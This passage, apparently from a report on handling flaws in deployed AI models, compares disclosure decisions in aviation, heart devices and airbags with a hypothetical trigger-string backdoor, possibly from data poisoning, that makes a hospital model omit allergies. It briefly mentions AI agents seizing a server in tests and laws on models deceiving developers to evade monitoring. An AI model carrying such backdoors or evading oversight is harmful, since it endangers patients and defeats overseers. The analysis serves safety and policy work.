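Suppose the rumour in the example is true and staying on the model causes 3 units of harm a month. Moving to the backup causes only 2, so every hospital should want to move whatever the others do. Reassurance might persuade them to stay, but their patients would suffer for it. The hospitals need a repair or a larger backup. Until they get one, sharing out the backup only determines which tasks it protects.

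Restoring confidence did not fix Northern Rock's problems either. While it relied on public support, the bank kept selling mortgages of up to 125% of a home's value, lending more than £1.8 billion this way between September 2007 and February 2008. The bank lost £1.4 billion in 2008, and at the end of that year these mortgages made up about 30% of its loans and 75% of its repossessions.

The danger of a run is a reason for the engineer's company to prepare briefly before it warns the hospitals. It could ask the record vendors and a rival developer how much spare capacity they have, divide it among the hospitals by task, and tell each hospital its share in the warning. Each additional party makes a leak more likely, so the company should have a version of the warning ready to send within the hour. Checking allergies by hand uses no backup capacity, so the company should immediately advise hospitals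 to do it, even if the negotiations over capacity have barely started.

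## Boeing 737 MAX and Airbus A320: keep flying or ground the fleet

An operator that learns of a flaw has to decide whether to keep using the system until a repair is ready. Aviation regulators have twice faced that decision over airliners with software-related flaws. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned pilots and let the fleet keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. A second MAX crashed less than five months later. In November 2025, after an Airbus A320 briefly pitched down in an incident that killed no one, European and American regulators ordered airlines to repair about 6,000 aircraft before they next carried passengers.

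### Software that pushed the nose down

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make it feel like the older model. A sensor on the fuselage measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too steep, MCAS tilted the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

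MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down for up to ten seconds, even though the aircraft was flying normally. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on their controls, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. To keep it from restarting, they had to flip two other switches that cut the power to the stabilizer's motor.

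The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. It harshly criticizes Boeing and the FAA, but it quotes their internal documents at length. Boeing wanted pilots to switch from older 737s without simulator training, and the FAA let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would react in four seconds. The investigators found no record that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

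### The warning to pilots

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS more than 20 times. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November, and the next day the FAA issued an *emergency airworthiness directive*, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition. Both documents listed symptoms and referred pilots to the existing checklist for a "runaway stabilizer", a stabilizer that moves by itself. Boeing had left MCAS out of its bulletin, and the FAA had deleted mention of it from its draft directive.

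The FAA explained the deletion in written answers that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) published with a hearing record. Officials thought that a name missing from the manuals could confuse a crew in an emergency, and that stopping the stabilizer mattered more than working out why it was moving. This argument is partly reasonable, since the same two switches cut the power whatever the cause, but pilots first had to recognise the problem. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the listed symptoms did not point clearly to MCAS, and that pilots would see different signs from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer.

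One symptom on the list was an alert that the aircraft's two angle sensors disagreed. More than 80% of MAX aircraft lacked a working alert because a software error had tied it to an optional extra. Boeing had known this since August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the crash.

Airlines demanded more information, and on 10 November Boeing described MCAS to them. Most MAX pilots had never heard of it. At a meeting with the American Airlines pilots' union on 27 November, a Boeing official predicted that new software would be ready in "maybe six weeks-ish".

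### How the FAA arrived at 15 crashes

FAA engineers meanwhile estimated how dangerous the MAX would be without a repair. They used the agency's standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). According to the National Academies' *Overview of TARAM* (2022), its basic formula is:

fleet risk = expected number of occurrences × probability that an occurrence ends in disaster × severity

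An occurrence here is a sensor failure that sets off MCAS. The expected number of occurrences depends on how often sensors fail, how many aircraft there are, how much they fly and how many years of service they have left. Severity is the share of the people exposed who would die. The FAA set it at 1.05, which allowed for five deaths on the ground for every 100 on board.

The engineers estimated 15.4 fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. They expected the fleet to reach 4,800 aircraft. House staff give the fleet's life as 30 years, while Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives it as about 45. The estimate already accounted for the warning to pilots.

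The weakest part of the calculation was its assumption about pilots. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the engineers assumed 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react correctly within ten seconds. At that rate, the projected 15.4 crashes imply that the engineers expected roughly 1,500 false activations. If one crew in ten failed instead, the same activations would cause about 150 crashes. Boeing's simulator test involved only one pilot, too few to establish a failure rate, but he was a professional tester and he failed. 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded* reports that the Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that the FAA lacked measurements of how pilots react in abnormal situations.

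### Why the estimate did not ground the fleet

The FAA has no fixed level of risk at which it grounds an aircraft. The Columbian reports that a fleet risk above 0.02 requires at least a directive. The MAX figure was 770 times that, but by then the FAA had issued a directive and Boeing was redesigning MCAS. Officials therefore treated the estimate as support for the steps they had taken, though it could have led them to reconsider whether those steps were enough. An FAA representative quoted in the Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’* said that such analyses often exaggerate the danger.

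Only the FAA's Administrator can order a grounding, and the House investigators could not establish whether anyone senior had seen the figure. Engineers presented the analysis to a review board in Seattle three times between 28 November and 6 February. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told the investigators that he did not know the details of the analysis. On 14 February he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off".

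The figure also looks less alarming over a few months than over 30 years. If 15.4 aircraft in a fleet of 4,800 crash over 30 years, there is one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years. The FAA expected the new software by July 2019. About 400 aircraft flying for seven months is about 230 aircraft-years, so the chance of a crash before the repair was about 1 in 40. The FAA's published explanations do not include this calculation, but a careful official could have accepted the wait on this basis.

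The FAA's crash rate fit the MAX's record poorly, since it implied only about a 1 in 55 chance of a crash by October 2018, when the first one happened. The MAX had by then been in service for 17 months and had flown about 170 aircraft-years, assuming the fleet grew steadily to around 240. If the engineers had ignored their model and counted one crash in 170 aircraft-years, they would have put the chance of another by July at about 75%. That method overstates the danger, because nobody would have made the calculation if the aircraft hadn't crashed. But when two reasonable methods give estimates as far apart as 2.5% and 75%, the lower one is a poor basis for keeping a fleet flying.

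The FAA could have replied that the Lion Air pilots had received no warning and that later crews, who had been warned, would do better. The decision to keep flying then depended on how much the warning helped, which nobody had measured. Boeing also delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, so the number of people exposed to the flaw kept growing.

### The second crash and the grounding

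On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Flight recordings showed that the crew had cut the power to the stabilizer motor, as the warning advised. They could not move the stabilizer by hand, and switched the power back on.

China, Britain, France, Germany and many other countries grounded the MAX within two days. On the evening of 12 March, the FAA still said it had no basis to ground it. The next morning, Boeing showed officials that the two flights had followed similar paths and that a part from the wreckage was in the position in which MCAS can operate. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon.

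At least one FAA engineer had wanted to act sooner. The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges* describes a draft estimate of a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. Officials set it aside because it lacked detailed flight data and managers had not reviewed it. The December estimate implied a chance of about 1% over the same period. In a 2023 report, the inspector general concluded that the FAA had followed its usual process by waiting for data, but that the process was outdated (CNN, 2023).

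The grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing more than $20 billion. MCAS had been on the MAX from its first passenger flight, so Boeing had no earlier approved version to restore. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records that Boeing submitted a new software design that used two flight control computers at once. In January 2020 updated software stopped the computers on a test aircraft from starting, a fault that had not appeared in simulators. Three months later Boeing announced two more software problems, one of which could also cause a runaway stabilizer. In November 2018 a warning had seemed sufficient because the repair was expected to take six weeks, but it took two years.

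### The A320 order of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark began to descend without a command from its pilots. The autopilot corrected the descent after several seconds, according to Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025). Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a computer that helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive* explains that in a worse case, the computer might move the control surfaces far enough to overstress the aircraft.

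Airbus told airlines on Friday 28 November, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive the same day. The FAA followed at once. ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025) reports that each affected aircraft needed a sound computer before its first flight on 30 November. An unrepaired aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair site.

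Most aircraft needed only a return to the previous software. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) says this took a few hours at most and mechanics could do it between flights, although some older aircraft needed new hardware. According to Airbus, fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting by Monday 1 December.

Even if each of the 6,000 aircraft had lost a full day, airlines would have lost about 16 aircraft-years of flying. The MAX grounding kept 387 aircraft idle for 20 months, or about 645 aircraft-years, not counting the roughly 400 new ones that Boeing had built but could not deliver.

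Stopping each A320 for a few hours caused little disruption, so EASA did not need to be certain about the danger. The case therefore does not show that regulators would ground a fleet for months after one incident without deaths. When regulators outside the United States grounded the MAX with no repair in sight, two crashes had already killed 346 people on board. Even the A320 fleet kept flying with the flaw for the 29 days between the incident and the order.

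### What AI models have and lack

Four things made the A320 order quick and tolerable, and AI models have them only in part.

| | 737 MAX after Lion Air | A320 after JetBlue | AI model used by hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier version ready to restore | No | Yes, for most aircraft | Often, but it may have the same flaw |
| A list of every copy in use | Yes | Yes | Partial, and split between developer and resellers |
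| A regulator able to stop its use | Yes, but it only warned | Yes | Only through improvised powers, so far |
| Action after one event without deaths | No, even after 189 deaths | Yes | Sometimes |

A developer that hosts its own model can restore an earlier version even faster than an airline can, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A bigger obstacle is the lack of a list showing who uses each model. Regulators know who operates each airliner, and the FAA sent its directive to every known American owner and operator. EASA (2026) identifies the faulty and sound computers by part number, so a mechanic can tell which one is on board. A hospital that buys record software may not know which company's model it contains, let alone which version. If software vendors had to display the exact version, a warning about one version would at least reach people who could act on it.

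The US government forced the withdrawal of Fable 5 with export controls written for another purpose, and under its order no user could restore service by making a repair. EASA's order applied to each aircraft separately, so an aircraft could carry passengers again as soon as its computer was sound. A similar order for AI could bar a hospital from using a flawed version for prescribing until the hospital switched to a sound one, without interrupting anyone else's service.

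Willingness to act has varied widely. Washington quickly issued an order against Fable 5, while OpenAI restarted its hacking tests after its agents had taken over a server. A low-cost repair like the A320's would make early action easier, so developers have a practical reason to keep a tested earlier version running.

### Why a warning is a weak repair

A warning leaves the flaw in place, so people have to compensate for it. MAX pilots had to do so within seconds, with several alarms going off at once. The US National Transportation Safety Board later criticised Boeing for not considering those alarms when it assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. The House investigators cite a 2016 dissertation whose author concluded that startled pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities.

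A doctor reading a discharge summary has more time than a pilot, but no alarm alerts her to an error, so only telling her to watch for missing allergies would achieve little. A pharmacist who compares every summary with the patient's allergy record can find a missing allergy without first suspecting an error.

The engineer's company could also test that check before relying on it, by removing allergies from a few hundred test summaries, mixing them with sound ones, and counting how many of the omissions the pharmacists catch. Suppose the string reaches 20 real summaries a day across all the hospitals. If pharmacists miss 1% of the omissions, one gets through every five days, but if they miss 20%, four get through every day. The FAA assumed a 1% failure rate for pilots without running that kind of test.

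Temporary warnings also tend to stay in place longer than planned. In 2023, two bird strikes on MAX aircraft set off a safety device in the engine, which let smoke into the aircraft. The FAA again relied partly on instructions to pilots. Hoodline's *Feds Rip FAA Over 737 Max Engine Smoke Scare in Cockpits* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the inspector general was still urging the agency to track the schedule for a permanent software repair. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* adds that training simulators did not properly reproduce the problem, and that the number of aircraft needing the repair kept rising as Boeing built more.

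If the engineer's company decides to warn hospitals and leave the model running, it should stop connecting new hospitals until the repair is ready. It should also announce a date on which it will switch the model off for discharge summaries and prescribing if the repair isn't ready by then. It should choose that date before it knows how late the repair will be.

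## Guidant defibrillators and Takata airbags: when removal carries its own risk

Removing a flawed device from a patient's chest can kill the patient, whereas grounding an aircraft costs money and strands passengers but rarely injures anyone. Guidant, an American maker of heart devices, gave this risk as its reason for not telling doctors for three years that one of its defibrillators could fail. The flaw in Takata's airbags was public, but carmakers could not get enough parts to repair tens of millions of vehicles at once.

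### A flaw fixed only in new devices

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heartbeat and delivers an electric shock if the rhythm becomes dangerous. In some of Guidant's Ventak Prizm 2 DR devices, the insulation around a wire deteriorated, so the device could short-circuit while charging and fail to deliver a shock the patient needed.

*Report of the Independent Panel of Guidant Corporation* (Myerburg, Apostolakis and colleagues, 2006) gives the most detailed account. Guidant commissioned the panel, which was mostly doctors, and gave it access to staff and files. Guidant learned of the flaw in 2002, changed how it made the device that April, and made a second change in November. It reported individual failures to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) but told neither doctors nor patients about the flaw. It also left the old stock in circulation. In the year or so after the first change,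 surgeons implanted about 4,000 unfixed devices, including 1,300 that Guidant shipped from its own inventory.

In April 2003 Guidant's engineers closed their file on the failures. The engineer who took charge of monitoring them chose not to reopen it because new devices no longer had the flaw, although thousands of patients still had old ones. The chief medical officer of the heart-device division heard about the problem in March 2004, in a casual conversation with a sales representative. Guidant reopened the file that November, after 21 failures.

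On 4 March 2005, Guidant learned that another patient with a Prizm defibrillator had survived a cardiac arrest (Meier, 2005, *New Report of Problems at Guidant*). Ten days later Joshua Oukrop, a 21-year-old student with a genetic heart disease, died while mountain biking in Utah. People rarely inspect a defibrillator after its owner dies, because most patients are old and doctors attribute the death to heart disease. Guidant's engineers did examine Oukrop's and found that it had short-circuited.

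### The doctors who called a reporter

In May, Guidant executives visited two of Oukrop's doctors, Barry Maron and Robert Hauser, at the Minneapolis Heart Institute. A *New York Times* article by Meier, reposted by bunrab (2007) in *October 20-28, 2005 posts*, describes the meetings. The executives told Maron of 25 other short circuits and said that Guidant had fixed the problem in 2002. When Maron asked what they would tell other doctors, Joseph Smith, the division's medical director, said they planned to tell them nothing. Smith feared that doctors would remove devices unnecessarily or that frightened patients would insist on it. Guidant believed that infections and other complications of surgery would do more harm than the flaw.

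Hauser had once been president of the company that became Guidant's heart-device business, and now ran a database of device failures. Smith suggested that he and Guidant write a journal article about the flaw together. Both doctors urged the company to warn their colleagues, but it refused, so Maron called a reporter. Guidant wrote to doctors in late May, just as the *Times* was publishing the story. Meier (2005), in *Citing Flaws, Maker Recalls Heart Devices*, reports that on 17 June Guidant recalled the Prizm and two Contak Renewal models that had a similar flaw. When a recalled device is implanted, patients and their doctors still have to decide about surgery.

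Reporting the flaw to the regulator had not been enough. The FDA received reports of Oukrop's death and the earlier near-death on 10 May, but began looking into Guidant's handling of the flaw only after the *Times* story, two weeks later. Myerburg and colleagues concluded that without the story, Guidant's rules would not have led to a letter to doctors or a recall.

Maron and Hauser had given the company a chance to act first, though without the fixed deadline that software researchers use. They could then reveal everything they knew because, unlike a jailbreak, the flaw was of no use to attackers. Guidant also could not dismiss the two doctors, since they did not work for it, whereas the engineer with the allergy string could lose their job.

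### Weighing replacement against failure

By December 2005 Guidant had confirmed 32 failures, two of them associated with deaths, among about 26,000 Prizm devices made before April 2002. It projected a failure rate of 0.10% to 0.24% for the devices still in patients. These figures are probably too low, since Guidant could count only failures that were noticed and reported.

Nobody had measured the risk of replacing recalled defibrillators when Guidant decided to stay silent. Paul Gould, Andrew Krahn and other Canadian doctors published the first good estimate in *Complications associated with implantable cardioverter-defibrillator replacement in response to device advisories* (2006). They surveyed 17 hospitals with 2,915 patients whose defibrillators were under safety notices, and 533 had theirs replaced. Over an average follow-up of about three months, 43 of the 533 (8.1%) had complications.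 Thirty-one needed another operation, and two died after surgeons removed infected equipment. Among all 2,915 patients, doctors reported three malfunctions related to the notices, and none harmed anyone.

The complication rate surprised the researchers. Krahn says in Elrod (2006), *Complication Rates Associated With ICD Generator Replacement*, that people generally quote a risk of 1% for minor surgery. A later review, *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads*, cites two other studies of replacing the device alone that also found higher rates, between 4% and 5% for major complications.

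The Canadian figures make Guidant's argument look stronger than it is. Most of the harm from surgery occurs soon afterwards, while a flawed device can fail at any time as long as it stays implanted. Most surgical complications are also less serious than a device failing to deliver a needed shock. It would be fairer to compare deaths over the remaining life of the device.

Let *f* be the chance that the device fails in that time, *d* the chance that a failure kills the patient, and *s* the chance that the operation does. Replacing the device saves lives on average if *f* × *d* is greater than *s*, that is, if *f* is greater than *s*/*d*.

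For patients who depend on their device completely, such as those whose hearts would stop without a pacemaker, *d* is close to 1. A defibrillator patient may never need a shock, so we assume *d* is 0.1 for her. The Canadian deaths put *s* at 2 in 533, or 0.38%, but with only two deaths the true figure could plausibly be from 0.05% to 1.3%. The table therefore also shows results for a safer operation.

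| Deaths per 10,000 patients | Patient who depends on the device (*d* = 1) | Patient who may never need it (*d* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the device in, if 0.24% fail | 24 | 2.4 |
| Replace it, if the operation kills 0.1% | 10 | 10 |
| Replace it, if the operation kills 0.38% | 38 | 38 |

At a failure rate of 0.24%, replacement makes sense only for the dependent patient, and only with the safer operation. With that operation, the failure rate would have to exceed 0.1% to justify replacement for the dependent patient and 1% for the other patient. At the Canadian death rate, these thresholds rise to 0.38% and 3.8%.

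*Management of recalled pacemakers and implantable cardioverter-defibrillators* uses a fuller model and gets similar results, with a threshold of 0.3% for patients who depend on a pacemaker and 3% for most defibrillator patients. The defibrillator threshold falls to about 1% if only one operation in a thousand is fatal, or if the patient's risk of a fatal rhythm is close to 20% a year. In *Survival rates as a guide to implanted cardioverter-defibrillator replacement strategies*, Gula, Massel and colleagues (2007) used the Canadian data to estimate five-year survival at 60.38% with replacement and 60.66% without it, a difference too small to be meaningful.

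Guidant was therefore probably right that most Prizm patients should keep their devices. Based on these averages, even Oukrop might have been better off keeping his, though both of his doctors said they would have replaced it.

Guidant was also right that doctors might overreact. Myerburg and colleagues cite a survey in which up to 30% of heart rhythm specialists recommended replacing defibrillators with a malfunction rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, replacing 10,000 devices would prevent at most one death, while the operations would cause about ten deaths even if only 0.1% of them were fatal.

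The case of Guidant's rival Medtronic shows how such overreaction could harm patients. In February 2005 Medtronic told doctors that the batteries in one of its models could drain too quickly, a problem it thought might affect 0.2% to 1.5% of devices. Doctors replaced about 13,000 of the 87,000 devices. According to the Indianapolis business newspaper IBJ, Medtronic spent $18 million on replacements and reported no deaths from the flaw. But that count leaves out deaths from replacement surgery. At the Canadian death rate, 13,000 operations would have killed about 49 people, and at the bottom of the plausible range about six. Medtronic's openness may therefore have led to deaths, though some of the patients would otherwise have died when their batteries failed.

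### Why doctors and patients still needed the facts

The danger of surgery was no reason for Guidant to let surgeons implant 4,000 more unfixed devices, because those patients were going to have an operation anyway and their surgeons could have used a fixed device. If the 4,000 failed at the same rate as the rest had by December 2005, about five of them short-circuited.

Guidant did much the same with the Contak Renewal. In August 2004 it stopped shipping the flawed version from its factory, but a committee recommended that surgeons keep implanting the roughly 370 devices already in hospitals or with sales staff. The following January the committee discussed waiting for better statistics, and noted that by the time it had them, surgeons would have implanted most or all of the flawed devices, making a recall "moot".

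Whether a patient should have a flawed device replaced depended on facts that Guidant did not have. It knew roughly how often the device failed, but not whether a particular patient's heart had needed shocks before, whether she was prone to infection, or how safe surgery was at her hospital. Researchers quoted by Healio (2006) advised each hospital to weigh the patient's dependence on the device against its own surgical risk. A patient who kept her device could also have used the warning, for instance by staying within reach of an ambulance. Maron (2006) told the US Senate that Guidant had in effect taken over the medical management of thousands of patients. According to BioWorld, one of the company's own advisers had made the same objection in a memo before the story broke, writing that Guidant had violated a "sacred obligation".

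Secrecy also kept Guidant from finding out how dangerous its devices were. In June 2005 it predicted that 0.20% to 0.59% of Contak Renewals would fail over their lifetime. By September, after more failures had come to light and it had tested hundreds of returned devices, it predicted 0.72% to 1.83% for those still in patients. The upper figure is high enough to justify surgery for some patients. Guidant didn't have a good estimate of either the risk of failure or the risk of surgery, and a company needs both to say that replacing a device is more dangerous than leaving it in.

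Guidant could have reduced needless surgery by explaining the risks when it announced the flaw. Myerburg and colleagues thought it pointless to tell patients to consult their doctors without giving the doctors information on which to base a decision. A one-page letter could have stated the failure rate, the risks of surgery and the kinds of patient for whom replacement made sense. Instead, patients got alarming news in instalments. Angela Martin, a patient in Iowa whose defibrillator had never fired, was at first content to wait until its battery ran down before replacing it. After reading about repeated recalls that summer, she asked for a new one.

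Guidant had also misled the FDA. The Justice Department's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Charged in Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems* (2010) alleges that in August 2003 the company falsely told the agency that its changes to the Prizm did not affect safety. Guidant later pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and a judge ordered it to pay more than $296 million, according to the department's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Sentenced for Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems*.

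### Takata: deciding whose car comes first

Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators whose propellant deteriorated over years of heat and humidity. In a crash, a deteriorated inflator could explode and kill the driver or a passenger. The recall covered about 37 million American vehicles with 50 million of these airbags, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. An inflator made for one model did not necessarily fit another, which slowed production of replacements. Switching off the airbags in the meantime would have left people without airbag protection in a crash.

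In November 2015 NHTSA took charge of the schedule through its *Coordinated Remedy Order With Annex A; Coordinated Remedy Program Proceeding* (2015), which set out obligations for the carmakers and Takata. The agency ranked vehicles by risk and eventually divided them into 12 priority groups. The oldest cars in the hottest and most humid regions came first because their inflators were the most likely to explode. Carmakers did not start on the last two groups until 2020. Millions of people therefore drove for years with an airbag the regulator knew was defective, while the available parts went to people in greater danger.

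By November 2016, new tests had shown that some airbags were far more likely to explode than the rest. The agency urged owners of cars with those airbags not to drive them except straight to a dealer for repair. Replacement parts for those cars were already available, so owners who followed the warning would not be without a car for long. The agency's *Takata Recall Spotlight* page later listed certain Hondas and Acuras from 2001 to 2003, as well as 2006 Ford Rangers and Mazda B-Series trucks.

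Carmakers were supposed to repair the 20 million vehicles in the highest-priority groups by December 2017. They had repaired 65%, leaving about 7 million unrepaired, according to FenderBender's *NHTSA Wants to Meet with Automakers about Missing Takata Recall Deadline* (2018). IndustryWeek reported that 42% of repairs across the whole recall were still outstanding in May 2018. That figure is not directly comparable to the 25% of vehicles left unrepaired in an average American recall, because carmakers were still starting on new groups of vehicles. NHTSA later called the completion rate historically high for a recall of this size and complexity.

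In one year, carmakers halved the number of unrepaired vehicles in the top three groups. But according to an undated update on the recall, repairs had slowed in the earlier groups, which included some of the oldest and most dangerous vehicles. Old cars have often had several owners, so the current one is probably harder to find. NHTSA urged carmakers to send mobile repair crews and to look for owners through large employers and at sporting events.

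### Ranking the uses of a flawed model

NHTSA ranked cars by danger alone, since nearly every owner needed the same thing, a new inflator. Hospitals that use a flawed AI model differ in their fallbacks as well. For the engineer's allergy string, a ranking by both might look like this:

| Use of the model | Danger if it omits an allergy | Fallback | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries where doctors can still write their own | High | Ready | Switch the model off now |
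| Discharge summaries where the hospital has cut those staff | High | None | Add a pharmacist's check, and give this hospital the first places on any backup |
| Appointment letters | Low | Ready | Switch it off if that costs little |
| Billing codes | Low | None | Leave it running until the repair |

The case in the first row resembles the cars that nobody should drive, because the danger is high and a replacement is ready. The case in the second row is closer to an implanted defibrillator, because switching off the model could do more harm than the flaw. The inequality from the defibrillator example applies there, with the loss of the model in place of surgery.

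The engineer's company could not fill in this table by itself. NHTSA could rank a car by its age and the local climate, but a developer doesn't know which hospitals have cut their staff. Each hospital would have to rank its own uses of the model, and to do that it needs to know what the model gets wrong, how often, and in which tasks. The warning should also describe the dangers of switching the model off too quickly, so that hospitals don't overreact as the heart specialists did.

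A defibrillator patient could weigh the risks and decide about her own surgery. When a hospital uses a flawed AI model, its patients are most at risk, but the hospital chooses the model for all of them and may be thinking about cost. The hospital could at least tell patients about the flaw and let them ask for a summary written by a doctor. A power company cannot offer each household a choice of grid software, so somebody independent of the company has to speak for the public.

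Myerburg and colleagues proposed an arrangement that a developer could copy. A standing group of outside experts, including a specialist in ethics or patient advocacy, would advise the company on whom to tell. Guidant's usual rule was to open a file after four similar failures in a year. Under the proposal, a single event would be enough to involve the group if it carried a risk of death or serious injury, had a known or suspected cause, and was likely to happen to other patients. If the danger was obvious, the company would act first and inform the group afterwards. The engineer's finding meets all three conditions, even though she knows of no patient who has been harmed.

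The developer would also have to follow up its warning. In the Takata recall, the most dangerous cars were among the hardest to get repaired. The hospitals slowest to respond to a warning may also be those with the fewest IT staff and the weakest fallbacks. The developer should keep a list of hospitals that haven't confirmed what they have done and telephone them, starting with those that use the model for prescribing.

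## Who must be told by law

Guidant had to report deaths and serious malfunctions to the FDA, as American makers of medical devices still must, and the FDA can order a recall. Lawmakers have only recently given developers of AI models similar duties, and some of the most important had not taken effect by December 2026. Most of the duties in force apply only after something has gone wrong, so a developer that finds a flaw before then often has no legal duty to tell anybody.

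### Reporting in the European Union

The EU's AI Act binds developers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 20 is its most useful rule for someone who discovers a flaw, because a flaw alone can trigger it. A developer with reason to think that its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform operators. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the developer must also investigate the cause and tell the authorities. Under Article 26, operators who have reason to think a system is dangerous must stop using it and alert the developer and the authorities.

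Both articles cover only "high-risk" systems, and neither applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including power and water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date stay exempt unless their developers significantly change the design, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

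The list of high-risk uses also leaves out much of what hospitals and utilities do with AI. For infrastructure, it covers safety components in electricity, gas, heating, water, road traffic and critical digital systems. The July amendments exclude tools that serve only convenience or optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety, so a utility's demand forecasting tool could be covered or excluded. Hospital software is covered mainly when it counts as a medical device, and a program that drafts discharge summaries may not count as one.

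Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers must report within 15 days, or within ten days if someone may have died and two days for such disruption of infrastructure, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. Article 73 formally took effect in August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk did not, so it covers few systems before December 2027.

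Even then, the two-day deadline may rarely matter. Under the draft guidance, Article 73 would apply only to breaches of fundamental rights in sectors with equivalent reporting rules. Operators of critical infrastructure would report other incidents under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, which requires a first warning within 24 hours. But that warning comes from the operator, who may not know that the model was at fault.

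Article 55 of the EU AI Act, already in force, requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines of two days for infrastructure disruption, five for a serious security breach such as theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories also commit to updating their risk report to the AI Office when they have reason to think their case for a model's safety no longer holds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

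The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices. From 11 September 2026, it requires manufacturers to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. They must also inform affected users, which few of the other rules require. However, the Act generally doesn't cover online services that aren't part of a product, and many operators use AI models through such services.

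### Reporting in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) sets the same 24-hour limit for imminent danger but allows only 72 hours for other incidents, starting when the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred.

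New York amended its law in March 2026 to align it with California's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amended New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
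2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also arise in one of a few specified ways, such as the model escaping human control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight.

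The engineer's allergy string does not qualify, since nobody has been hurt. If a patient died and an intruder had altered the weights, the developer would have to report it. If the backdoor came from poisoned web pages instead, the developer might not have to, because nobody would have broken in. The engineer can't yet tell which happened. The laws also cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so they exclude equally capable models trained with fewer, even if many hospitals use them.

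Both state laws may be short-lived. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill from June that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

A federal rule, CIRCIA, will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. In July, Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported the agency's September target, but CISA didn't send the rule to the White House until 1 October, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that the rule was still awaiting review on 10 November.

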